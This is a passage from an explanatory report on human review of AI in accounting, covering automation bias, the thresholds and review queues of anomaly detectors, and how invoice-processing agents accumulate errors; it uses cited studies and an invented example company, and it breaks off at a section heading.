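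Experiments may well exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. That is more encouraging if the reviewer is a credit controller who knows the customers than if it is a temporary clerk. But the physicians were also experts on a familiar task, so an employer can't assume that expertise is enough.

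### What accountants do

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, provide the main field evidence from finance. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one vendor's AI-based accounting software. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), weekly client support increased by 55% among adopters, and about 8.5% of accountants' time moved from routine data entry to higher-value work. Both figures measure productivity, not how many errors the accountants missed.

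The study's findings on experience are more useful for designing a review. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs even when the software flagged them as uncertain. The warnings therefore helped junior staff least, although they needed them most. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. Software that attaches a confidence level to its output is partly a decision-assist system, so these results apply only loosely to a drafted email.

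Knowing about the risk doesn't remove it. CFO Dive reports that 62% of accountants in the same study were concerned about errors and inaccuracy. A year-long study at one mid-tier UK practice, commissioned by ICAS (2026), the Scottish accountants' institute, found that 72% of respondents worried about errors or incorrect decisions. The Accountant reports that about 53% of respondents in the ICAS study used generative AI to draft emails or refine text, and 46% used it to summarise meetings or long documents.

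An experiment with auditors suggests a practical remedy, although it did not test AI. The auditors worked with a data test that contained a warning sign of fraud. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of those who had developed the test said more work was needed and raised it with a supervisor or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. A copilot's user always inherits work they did not develop. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026) reports that a brief memo on how the test was developed reduced the effect of inheriting a test. A copilot could attach a similar note to a variance commentary, listing the accounts it searched, the period it covered and the records it could not open.

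Finance professionals can trust AI too much or too little. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment on the value of a patent in which managers at companies that use AI gave more weight to an AI system's audit evidence than to a human's. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports the opposite tendency among auditors, who discounted good specialist advice that drew on AI and then accepted more aggressive estimates from management. Training reviewers only to be suspicious could therefore lead them to reject correct drafts as well as wrong ones. Direct evidence on how generative AI affects auditors' judgment is still limited. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) proposes two experiments but contains no results.

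### When drafts multiply faster than reviewers

Software development offers longer records, because developers already review one another's work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before it is merged into the main program. Merging is what this report calls the commit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI, and ten months later the company came close to it.

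Total pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

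Visible quality did not worsen. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use, and its developers chose when to start using it.

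The pattern is less uniform in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of heavy users may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without explicit review.

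The finding about workload should carry over to finance, because it concerns people's time rather than code. If an accounts team triples its drafts but has only 50% more reviewers, they can give each draft half as much attention. The reassuring finding on quality carries over less well, because developers can run automated tests before a merge and restore the previous version afterwards. Staff can't test a customer email that way or undo it once it is sent, and they can correct a wrong posting only after someone has found it.

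### Five hundred drafts

The number of wrong drafts that go out equals the number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those that reviewers miss. Suppose the fictional company's staff review 500 drafted emails a month, and 4% of them, or 20, are materially wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of those, or 12, the other 8 go out. If they missed two thirds, as the physicians did, about 13 would go out.

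The table shows how three changes would affect the result, assuming each reading takes two minutes. All the figures, including the catch rates, are invented, and the results are averages.

| Change | Assumption | Wrong drafts that go out | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewers catch 60% | 8 | 17 hours |
| Source links | Reviewers catch 80% | 4 | 17 hours |
| Independent second reviewer | Catches 60% of the remaining 8 | About 3 | 33 hours |
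| Second reviewer who trusts the first | Catches 25% of the remaining 8 | 6 | 33 hours |
| Half as many drafts | Reviewers catch 60% | 4 | 8 hours |

Source links are the easiest change to make, but they may not always help. The research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an output is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. By that reasoning, a link that opens the purchase order at the line with the price should help, but a link to a 90-page contract could make the summary look well supported without getting anyone to read the relevant clause.

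A second reviewer helps most when the two readings are independent. If the second person sees a colleague's approval at the top of the screen, the second reading may add little. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The second reviewer could check the records for the price, the date and any promise before opening the draft. Reading only the 100 drafts in which an error would do the most harm would take about three hours, at two minutes each.

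A company can reduce both errors and the amount staff must read by dropping drafts nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 healthcare professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. An invoice team could have the copilot draft only when a clerk asks. If employees instead write the other 250 emails themselves, the company must count their mistakes too.

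### Whether review cancels the time saved

Critics of copilots object that checking a draft properly takes as long as writing the text, and studies of patient messages partly support them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds a message, though reviewing and editing the drafts might offset that gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were inconsistent across live pilots and that clinicians edited almost every draft before sending it, although many felt that their burden had fallen.

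A Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians is more critical. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the AI drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. The researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what physicians would write, which indicates how much editing a draft needs but measures time only indirectly.

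The answer depends on how long the check takes. Suppose an employee of the fictional company needs five minutes to write an email, or one minute to ask for a draft and two to review it. The copilot saves two minutes an email, or about 17 hours over 500 drafts. A second reader who also spent two minutes on each draft would use up all of that time. The company might still accept that if the second review cut the number of wrong emails from 8 to 3. It should also compare the 8 with its record before the copilot. If employees used to make a material mistake in 2% of the emails they wrote, 10 wrong emails went out each month.

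The objection is strongest for a contract summary used to make a legal decision, because a reviewer who must look for missing clauses ends up reading most of the contract. It is weak for a payment reminder with three figures, each linked to its source. The productivity gains among the accountants Choi and Xie studied also count against it as a general rule, though their software does more than draft. A company can test whether the objection applies to its own work by measuring the total time from request to commit and adding the hours staff later spend correcting what went out. Counting only finished drafts would be misleading. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of merged changes reflected the gain in speed but not the fact that people were reviewing less of the work.

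## Setting thresholds and review queues for systems that score or flag

A clerk who uses a copilot sees every draft before it goes out. A decision-assist system is meant to spare people that reading, so nobody reviews most records. Suppose the fictional company's error detector flags 239 of the month's 10,000 invoices. Even if the clerks judge all 239 perfectly, they have no influence over the other 9,761. Whoever set the threshold, perhaps months earlier, decided what would happen to those. Control over individual records therefore matters less here than control over the threshold, the queue and the invoices that nobody opens.

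### How the software arrives at a score

A duplicate check, like the one that caught two invoice numbers differing only by a hyphen, rates how closely each detail matches between two invoices and combines the ratings into one weighted score. A person may set the weights, or the system may derive them from past pairs that staff labelled as true or false duplicates.

Journal entries rarely come with such labels, according to *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025). Auditors must test the entries in every annual audit, and according to *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) they rely mainly on rules and known patterns. A rule might flag every entry posted at a weekend. With few labelled examples to train on, many machine-learning detectors learn what normal entries look like and score each entry by how far it departs from them. The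 score measures how unusual an entry is, not how likely it is to be wrong, so an annual insurance payment can score high even though it is usually correct.

Credit and fraud models can learn from outcomes. A credit model identifies traits that distinguished past customers who failed to pay, such as earlier late payments, and uses them to estimate the chance that a new customer will fail to pay. A company might offer 30 days' credit when that chance is below 3%, ask for payment in advance when it is above 10%, and send everyone in between to a credit controller. Extra legal duties apply if the customer is a private individual. A payment-fraud model learns in the same way from payments that turned out to be fraudulent, but its score has to be ready before the money leaves.

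Sales lead ranking, a common CRM feature, estimates which prospective customers are most likely to buy. Often nobody sets a threshold. If the sales team can call 50 people a week, the fiftieth-highest score is effectively the threshold, and it rises when a salesperson is on holiday because the team can make fewer calls. When the team misses someone who would have bought, it loses the sale, and no record shows the mistake.

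Vendors' product pages are little help in setting thresholds and review queues. Oracle lists anomaly alerts, transaction matching and fraud checks among its finance features, but the list doesn't explain how the software computes a score, where the threshold is set or how often the result is wrong. A buyer has to ask the vendor or test the software to find out.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

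In the fictional company, 50 of the 10,000 invoices are wrong. The detector flags 80% of the wrong invoices and 2% of the correct ones, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Correct invoice | 199 (false positives) | 9,751 (true negatives) | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

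Recall is the share of wrong invoices that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 239, or about 17%. If each review takes 12 minutes, the queue takes about 48 hours a month and still omits 10 wrong invoices.

The false alarm rate of 2% is the share of correct invoices that the detector flags. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are false, which is 83%. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of invoices correctly, compared with 97.9% for this one.

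Precision is low because errors are rare. The base rate, which is the share of all items that are wrong, affects precision as much as the quality of the detector does. With 500 wrong invoices instead of 50, the same detector would raise 400 true flags and 190 false ones, a precision of 68%. With 10 wrong invoices, it would raise 8 true flags and about 200 false ones, a precision of 4%. So if the company improves its purchasing and receives fewer wrong invoices, its detector will appear to get worse.

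Security teams, which monitor computer systems for attacks, have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even a highly accurate classifier produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. In one large monitoring centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Security figures illustrate the risk of false alarms, but they are a poor guide to how many an invoice system will produce, partly because invoice errors are much more common than attacks.

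### When a review pays for itself

Whether a precision of 17% is too low depends on what a review costs and what it saves. Let *p* be the probability that an invoice is wrong, *L* the loss that a review would avoid if it is, and *c* the cost of the review. The company can expect to lose *p × L* on an invoice it doesn't review, so it should review when *p × L* is greater than *c*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *c ÷ L*.

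Suppose a clerk costs the fictional company $50 an hour, so a 12-minute review costs $10, and an average wrong invoice costs it $800. The threshold for review is then a 1.25% chance of error (10 ÷ 800). An invoice with a 98% chance of being correct is worth reviewing, because its 2% chance of error is above the threshold.

*L* is the loss avoided, which is usually less than the amount of the error. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the wrong invoices they review, *L* falls to $480 and the threshold rises to about 2.1%. *L* also varies from invoice to invoice. For a duplicate of the $6,100 chair invoice, the threshold would be under 0.2%, and for a $60 duplicate it would be about 17%. A single threshold for all invoices sends too many small ones to the clerks and too few large ones.

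The rule applies to the next invoice the company might add to the queue, not to the average invoice already in it. The table, again with invented figures, groups the month's invoices by score.

| Score | Invoices | Wrong | Share wrong | Expected loss avoided per review | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 239 | 40 | 16.7% | $134 | Yes |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | $16 | Yes |
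| 0.40 to 0.59 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | $4 | No |
| Below 0.40 | 9,061 | 2 | 0.02% | $0.18 | No |

The company's threshold is 0.80, but under the cost rule it should be 0.60. The extra 300 reviews would cost $3,000 and avoid losses of $4,800. Recall would rise from 80% to 92%, and the queue would grow to 108 hours. Precision would fall to about 9%, so a manager who judged the detector by its precision would reject the change even though it saves money.

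The table also shows that a score can be far from a probability, since only about 2% of invoices that score 0.70 are wrong. The company can learn the true share of wrong invoices in each band only by reviewing a sample from that band.

Some losses are hard to put into the formula. A false alarm may delay payment to an honest supplier, and refusing a credit application may lose the company a good customer. An error that matters for the financial statements may cost far more than the amount on the invoice. The company can add rough figures for these losses to *c* and *L*, or it can have a person review certain invoices, such as the first from any new supplier, whatever their score.

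### When the queue outgrows the staff

The cost rule assumes that somebody is free to do the reviews. Suppose the fictional company's clerks have 30 hours a month for them, enough for 150 of the 239 flags. If they take the flags in order of arrival, they will reach about 25 of the 40 true errors that were flagged. The other 15 wait in the queue, and the detector missed another 10. The vendor can still claim a recall of 80%, but the control catches only about half of the errors.

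Eighty-nine flags are left over each month, so after three months the backlog is larger than a full month's flags. The company must then either hold the invoices and pay suppliers late, or release them unreviewed on the due date, so the flags have no effect. It should choose between these before a backlog builds up. Otherwise each clerk will decide alone, probably after a supplier complains.

Clerks could also finish 239 reviews in 30 hours by cutting each one from 12 minutes to seven and a half, but nobody would know how many errors the rushing caused.

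When a backlog of flagged invoices builds up, clerks should start with those that have the largest expected loss, not the highest score. An invoice with a 10% chance of a $200 error has an expected loss of $20. One with a 3% chance of a $5,000 error has an expected loss of $150 and should come first. If there isn't time to review them all, the company can openly raise the threshold. Leaving flags unread also reduces the number of invoices reviewed, but nobody has approved the reduction, and the order of arrival determines which errors get through.

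In this example, though, the company should find more hours for review, because reviewing the other 89 flags would cost $890 and avoid losses of about $12,000. A backlog of reviews that are worth more than they cost is a reason to add staff, but a company can show that it has one only if it has measured the system's precision and its own losses.

A review queue can overflow in a day as well as over months. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a shared services centre used generative AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. At month-end, a wrong currency conversion setting caused the system to flag multiple matches as exceptions, and the close finished two days late. The centre added an automatic check of the currency rates each morning. An alarm on the size of the queue would also help. If a detector that normally raises 12 flags a day raises 200, the company should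 check the settings before asking staff to work through the flags.

### What detectors find in real and synthetic ledgers

Detectors differed widely in recent tests on journal entries. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based tests, a standard machine-learning method and several language models on 5,000 synthetic ledger entries, 50 of which were anomalous. The table gives precision, calculated from the paper's counts, and the time a team would spend on reviews at the fictional company's 12 minutes each.

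| Method | True flags | False flags | Missed | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 0 | 5% | 198 hours |
| Isolation Forest (machine learning) | 50 | 169 | 0 | 23% | 44 hours |
| GPT-5-mini (language model) | 50 | 466 | 0 | 10% | 103 hours |
| Mistral 8B (language model) | 48 | 12 | 2 | 80% | 12 hours |

The rules found every anomaly but raised 19 false alarms for each one. Mistral 8B missed two anomalies but cut the amount to review by more than 90%. By the cost rule, that trade-off is worthwhile unless the two missed entries are very expensive.

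The paper reports a precision of 0.53 for the rules. That figure matches the average of the precision for anomalous entries (5%) and for normal entries (100%). Such averages are common in machine learning, but a reviewer can't work out the length of the queue from them. A buyer should ask a vendor for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

On a real, anonymised ledger, the best combination in the same study was a language model given summary statistics and the Isolation Forest's verdict. It correctly flagged 256 entries, wrongly flagged 32 and missed 73. Without that verdict, the same model's false flags rose to 1,973. Nobody had confirmed which entries were wrong, so Kadir and colleagues labelled them using rule-based tests. The result therefore measures how well the model reproduces those rules, not how well it finds errors.

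*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), by Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, examines which errors detectors find. The researchers took four real company ledgers, the largest with about 280,000 postings, and altered 1.5% of the postings in five ways, such as giving some an extreme amount and assigning others to an account that appeared nowhere else. Nine detectors then ranked every posting, and the researchers looked at the first 100, as an auditor with time for 100 reviews would.

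On the largest ledger, three detectors averaged 98 altered postings in the first 100, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one kind, postings to an account never used before. An auditor who worked through the list would have tested one risk nearly 100 times and the other four hardly at all. A fourth detector, which scores a posting by its distance from the most similar ones, found only 34 altered postings, but they were of at least two kinds.

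To capture the difference, the researchers propose a measure called fair-share type recall. It divides the available reviews equally among the kinds of error, and if one kind has too few errors to fill its share, the spare reviews go to the others. Errors found count only up to the share for their kind, and the score is the average proportion of the shares filled. In their example, an auditor has 100 reviews for four kinds of error with 10, 30, 200 and 400 cases. The shares are 10, 30, 30 and 30, so a list of 100 true errors all from the largest kind scores only 0.25. On the largest ledger, the fourth detector scored at least 0.284, and the three with 98 hits scored at most 0.226.

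That ranking depends on treating all five kinds as equally important. When Gronewald and colleagues varied the weights at random, it held in 63% of cases. A company that is most concerned about unknown accounts might reasonably prefer one of the three detectors with 98 hits, but it should do so deliberately.

The same study found two other weaknesses on a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries. For five of the nine detectors, at least 96 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate. These legitimate entries involved rarely used accounts such as wages, rent and utilities, which are unusual only statistically. The detectors were also poor at finding errors in how two entries relate, such as a payment that refers to an unrelated transaction. The detector with the most hits in its first 1,000 entries ranked the first such payment 4,641st. At 12 minutes a review, an auditor would need about 930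 hours to reach it.

Even a model trained on the correct answers placed none of these payments in its first 1,000 entries, because it also scored one line at a time. Simply comparing each payment with the entry it referred to placed all 20 in the first 1,000. The researchers devised that comparison after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other data. The result still supports their advice to keep rule-based tests on linked documents. Three-way matching is one such test, so having an anomaly detector does not justify switching it off.

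Results from one ledger may not hold on another. Isolation Forest found all 50 anomalies in the AuditCopilot test, but on Gronewald and colleagues' synthetic ledger, only about 8 of the first 100 entries it flagged were true anomalies. All these studies rely on errors that someone planted or defined by rule, and real fraud may be harder to find. A company therefore has to measure precision and recall on its own records.

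### Whether reviewers act on a flag

A flag prevents a loss only if someone follows it up. Alert fatigue occurs when people are so overloaded with alerts, most of them false, that they stop giving each one proper attention. The 2026 survey of security alert screening defines it partly by two measurable quantities, the false positive rate and the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A company can set a tolerance for each. The share without a decision is easier to track because a company can measure it without knowing which alerts were right.

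*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites an extreme case from security, a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About half of the alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. Invoice queues also contain many such flags. For example, two identical $1,500 invoices from a cleaning company may look like duplicates but cover two different weeks of cleaning.

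In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that scepticism towards red flags was low when the tool's false positive rate was high. Under the cost rule, the fictional company should lower its threshold to 0.60, which puts 46 errors in the queue instead of 40. But if the extra false alarms made the clerks careless and they recognised only 80% of those errors, they would catch 37. Assuming they caught all 40 before, the change helps only if they recognise more than 87% of the 46. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore check afterwards how well the clerks are deciding, not just how many flags they close.

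Reviewers also have practical reasons not to pursue a flag. In a news release from NC State (2021), Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, explains that following one up can exceed the budget, delay other work and strain relations with a client. Most red flags also have innocent explanations. His team uses the term "costly skepticism" for reasonable doubt that costs money and finds nothing, and says that auditors have been punished for it. Rewarding it made auditors more likely to pursue red flags in some circumstances, but could backfire in others. An accounts team that measures its clerks by invoices cleared per hour punishes those who stop to phone a supplier. It would do better to count a well-documented false alarm as finished work.

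People are also less inclined to pursue a flag from a test they didn't build. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) showed this in an experiment with 173 experienced auditors in the Netherlands, who saw charts in which a division's sales grew steadily while its staff and floor space shrank sharply. The researchers attribute the auditors' greater reluctance to pursue flags from inherited tests to a weaker sense of ownership. They also report that in practice a central team often tests all the transactions and passes the anomalies to the auditors on the job, much as a clerk is handed a queue of flags.

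The explanatory memo raised follow-up on inherited tests only from 26% to 34%, according to NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), still far below the 54% among auditors who had built the test. A note on each flag, such as "same amount and order number as invoice 4471, three days earlier", takes little effort and is worth adding, but the company shouldn't expect it to solve the problem.

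People can also be too doubtful, like the auditors who discounted good advice that drew on AI. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) warn in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* that a mandatory check could encourage people to reject sound advice. They propose asking accountants to record their own estimate first, but have not yet tested this. Accountants may find it hard to give up a mistaken first estimate.

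Because both failures are plausible, the share of flags that clerks override is hard to interpret by itself. If the flags have a precision of 17%, good clerks should dismiss about 83% of them. The company again needs an independent second check, this time of a monthly sample of closed flags, including dismissed ones. It should count wrongly dismissed errors separately from wrongly blocked invoices because the remedies differ.

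### Who may change a threshold or silence a flag

Anyone who can change the threshold can empty the review queue. A manager under pressure to reduce a backlog could raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and have far fewer flags by the afternoon, with no sign that more errors were getting through. COSO recommends that more than one person control changes to detection logic, as with posting thresholds, and that the people who configure a system be separate from those who review its output. This separation matters even more where a score leads to automatic posting. A request to change the threshold should state how many flags, review hours and missed errors the company expects before and after the change, so that the second approver has something to check.

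Staff can also add rules that silence particular flags. For example, a cleaning company bills $1,500 every week, and the detector flags each invoice as a duplicate of the last. After a month, a clerk sensibly adds a suppression rule for duplicates from that supplier. A year later the company bills twice for the same week, and nobody notices because the rule hides the flag.

Suppression rules like this accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules and found that contributors had added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack. The study covers a shared library of security rules, not one company's settings or a finance system, but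 the cause it identifies would apply to an accounts team too. People can add an exclusion in a minute to stop an annoyance, but before removing one, somebody has to find out why it was there.

Who can trigger an exclusion also matters. An attacker without special access could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name just by choosing a filename. An invoice team would make a similar mistake if it suppressed flags on any invoice with "monthly retainer" in the description, because the supplier writes the description. An exclusion tied to a contract number and an amount in the company's own records is much harder to exploit.

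COSO recommends expiry dates for suppression rules, so the flags return unless someone renews the rule. For the cleaning company, the clerk could limit the exclusion to one invoice a week of up to $1,500 and let it expire with the contract. Before renewing it, a colleague could look through the flags it had suppressed. The rule should also state who asked for it and why, since the clerk may have left by then.

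### Checking the invoices nobody sees

Reviewers get no alert when a system misses an error. In another of COSO's cases, a compliance system used generative AI to look for duplicate vendors in the supplier file, where a second record for the same supplier can lead to a second payment. When staff added new vendors in a local currency format, the system failed to detect the matches. Reviewers would have seen fewer flags than usual, which from the queue alone looks the same as a clean supplier file. The system's owner fixed the problem by adding a step that converts all currency fields to one format before the comparison.

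Reviewing the queue lets a company measure precision but not recall. To estimate recall, it also has to check items the system didn't flag. A small random sample of these is of little use because errors among them are so rare. In the fictional company, 10 of the 9,761 unflagged invoices are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them nine times out of ten.

The company can learn more from the same review hours by adding three other checks. First, it can draw a separate sample from just below the threshold. If it reviews 100 of the 300 invoices that scored between 0.60 and 0.79, it should find about two errors, enough over a few months to show that the threshold is too high. Second, it can trace errors discovered in other ways. When a supplier returns a double payment, someone should look up the second invoice's score. Third, it can run known errors through a test copy of the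 system, including old duplicates with the date, currency or number format changed. This third check could have exposed the duplicate-vendor problem before any new vendor arrived.

None of these replaces the random sample. The near-threshold sample tests whether the threshold is in the right place, but a type of error the model doesn't detect may score 0.05 and so be left out of it. Tests with known errors cover only the changes that somebody thought of.

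### Drift, and what feedback leaves out

A detector that worked in January may fail by June because the invoices have changed, a problem known as drift. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI recorded expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model stopped recording the monthly cost. The team found the omission only in its month-end analysis, and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month.

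COSO's remedy for an expense-monitoring model is to retrain it whenever monthly precision or recall falls below a set level. People then test the new version alongside the old one, and both the control owner and the reviewers approve it before it goes live. This procedure is sound, but precision also falls when errors become rarer, as the base-rate example showed, and retraining won't help with that. Before retraining, the company should check whether the detector is flagging a larger share of correct invoices or finding fewer of the known test errors. If it is doing neither, it is probably as good as before.

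Retraining a detector on reviewers' decisions can narrow what it finds, because reviewers judge only the items it flagged. Gronewald and colleagues simulated an auditor who reviewed 100 entries in four rounds of 25, with the model retrained on the answers after each round. The auditor found 68.3 anomalies on average, compared with 40.0 from the original ranking. But the number of kinds found, out of eight, rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, and four kinds never appeared. In each run, one kind made up 79% to 91% of the anomalies found, compared with 57% to 80% when the model retrained without the auditor's answers. The test covered three runs on one synthetic ledger, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is general. A lender never finds out whether the customers its credit model turned away would have paid, and a sales team that calls only high-scoring leads gets no evidence about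 the others.

If the fictional company retrained its model on the assumption that every unflagged invoice was correct, the 10 missed errors would enter the training data as examples of good invoices. It should mark unreviewed invoices as unknown and add the results of its random and near-threshold samples to the training data. Gronewald and colleagues also suggest that such systems should look for kinds of error that do not appear in any reviewed entry, though they did not test a way to do so.

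The same clerks review these samples and the queue, so more samples mean fewer flagged invoices reviewed. If the company moved 15 of its 150 monthly reviews from flagged invoices to random ones, about two or three more flagged errors would go unread, costing it roughly $2,000. It could avoid that loss by spending $150 on three extra hours of a clerk's time.

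## How agents carry out multi-step work, and how they fail

If a detector misses a duplicate invoice, the invoice continues through a process that somebody else designed, whereas an agent that misses one may post it, schedule the payment and start on the next invoice. Once the agent has posted the duplicate, the mistake is in the ledger. A mistake at an early step also becomes part of the agent's input at every later step.

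### One invoice run

An agent consists of a language model, some tools and a program that connects the two, usually called a harness. A tool is a function in other software, such as "find purchase order" or "post invoice". The model writes a request that names a tool and the values to use, and the harness carries it out, because the model can't open the ERP system itself. The harness then adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next request.

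Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, describe this loop as thinking, acting and observing. In their set-up, the model ends the run by writing a reply that requests no tool, so a run that stops too early ends in the same way as a complete one.

In the fictional company, the agent's goal is to process the day's invoices under the payables policy. For the invoice for 50 chairs, it plans to read the PDF, check the invoice against the order and the delivery, post it and schedule the payment. For simplicity, matched invoices in this example don't need a manager's approval.

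| Tool call | Result the model reads | Change in the ERP system | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the PDF | 50 chairs at $122, total $6,100, with an order number | None | Find the order |
| 2. Find the purchase order | 50 chairs at $120 | None | Check what arrived |
| 3. Find the delivery record | 50 chairs received | None | Run the match |
| 4. Run the three-way match | Pass, price 1.7% above the order | Invoice marked as matched | Pick a ledger account and post |
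| 5. Post $6,100 to furniture | Entry accepted, with an entry number | Furniture and the debt to suppliers each rise by $6,100 | Schedule the payment |
| 6. Schedule the payment | Due date confirmed | Payment waits for the treasurer to release it | Start the next invoice |

Some steps check earlier ones. If the model misread the price as $132, the match would fail because that is 10% above the price on the order. But no later step would check the ledger account chosen at step 5, even if it were wrong.

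The ERP system rejects some bad requests by itself, such as an entry whose debits and credits don't balance. But *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a study of an agent that writes its own code to work in a live ERP system, notes that the software enforces only certain rules and leaves most of the business logic to the agent. For example, the software would accept 50 chairs posted as office supplies.

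The plan can also change during the run. If the delivery record showed only 45 chairs, the agent might look for a second delivery, write to the supplier or hold the invoice, without anyone having programmed that choice.

### Scripts, fixed workflows and agents

If a supplier leaves the order number off an invoice, a rule-based script that needs the number always puts the invoice in an error queue. A fixed workflow might call a model at that one step to work out which order the invoice belongs to, then apply the usual matching and posting rules. The model may pick the wrong order, but it can't skip the matching step. An agent might search by supplier and amount, find two open orders, read old emails to choose between them and carry on.

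The agent finishes work that the script would leave to a clerk, but it is harder to test. A company can list the paths through a script and try each one. In the fixed workflow, it can check the model's answers on a few hundred old invoices whose correct orders are known. An agent may take different steps when it processes the same test invoice again, so one successful test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

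Before companies assess the risks of generative AI, COSO advises them to ask whether simpler automation would do the job more reliably. A script is probably enough for invoices that arrive in a familiar layout with an order number. The reason to use an agent is to handle the remaining invoices, so the company should measure the agent's performance on those.

### How errors add up over six steps

If every step of a run has to be right, the chance that the whole run is right is the product of the chances for each step. Six steps at 99% each give 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. Over the fictional company's 10,000 invoices a month, about 585 runs would contain a fault. At 99.9% a step, about 60 would. To get down to 10, each step would have to succeed about 99.983% of the time.

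Longer runs are more likely to fail. Benchek and colleagues describe an accounting run that took 41 tool calls. If each call had a 99% chance of being right and all of them had to be right, 66% of such runs would succeed. That figure is probably too low, since an agent can notice a failed search and try again, and some calls don't affect the answer.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of a fault at another. Under that assumption, the fictional company's monthly fault count would be between about 540 and 630 in 19 months out of 20. Real faults tend to come in groups. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent misreads the new one, the company might have 300 faults in March and 1,500 in April, even if the average over the year is the same.

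Independence matters most when one agent checks another. Suppose the company adds a checking agent that catches 90% of errors planted at random. If it did as well on the first agent's mistakes, about 59 of the 585 faulty runs would get through. But both agents may work from the same garbled PDF text or run on the same model. If the checker therefore catches only 30% of the mistakes, about 410 faulty runs get through. KPMG warns that an agent may even rationalise another agent's inaccurate output to complete its own task.

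Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Benchek and colleagues found cases where models from different companies made the same ones. On one task, models from Anthropic and OpenAI both reported the floor area of a single new lease as the company's total. On another, models from OpenAI and Meta posted the same kind of wrong cost variance, taken from the same source. COSO's list of ways to validate output includes comparison with other AI models and comparison with a fixed algorithm. For an invoice, the fixed algorithm is safer where one exists, because a three-way match doesn't misread documents in the ways a language model does.

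### What benchmarks of business work find

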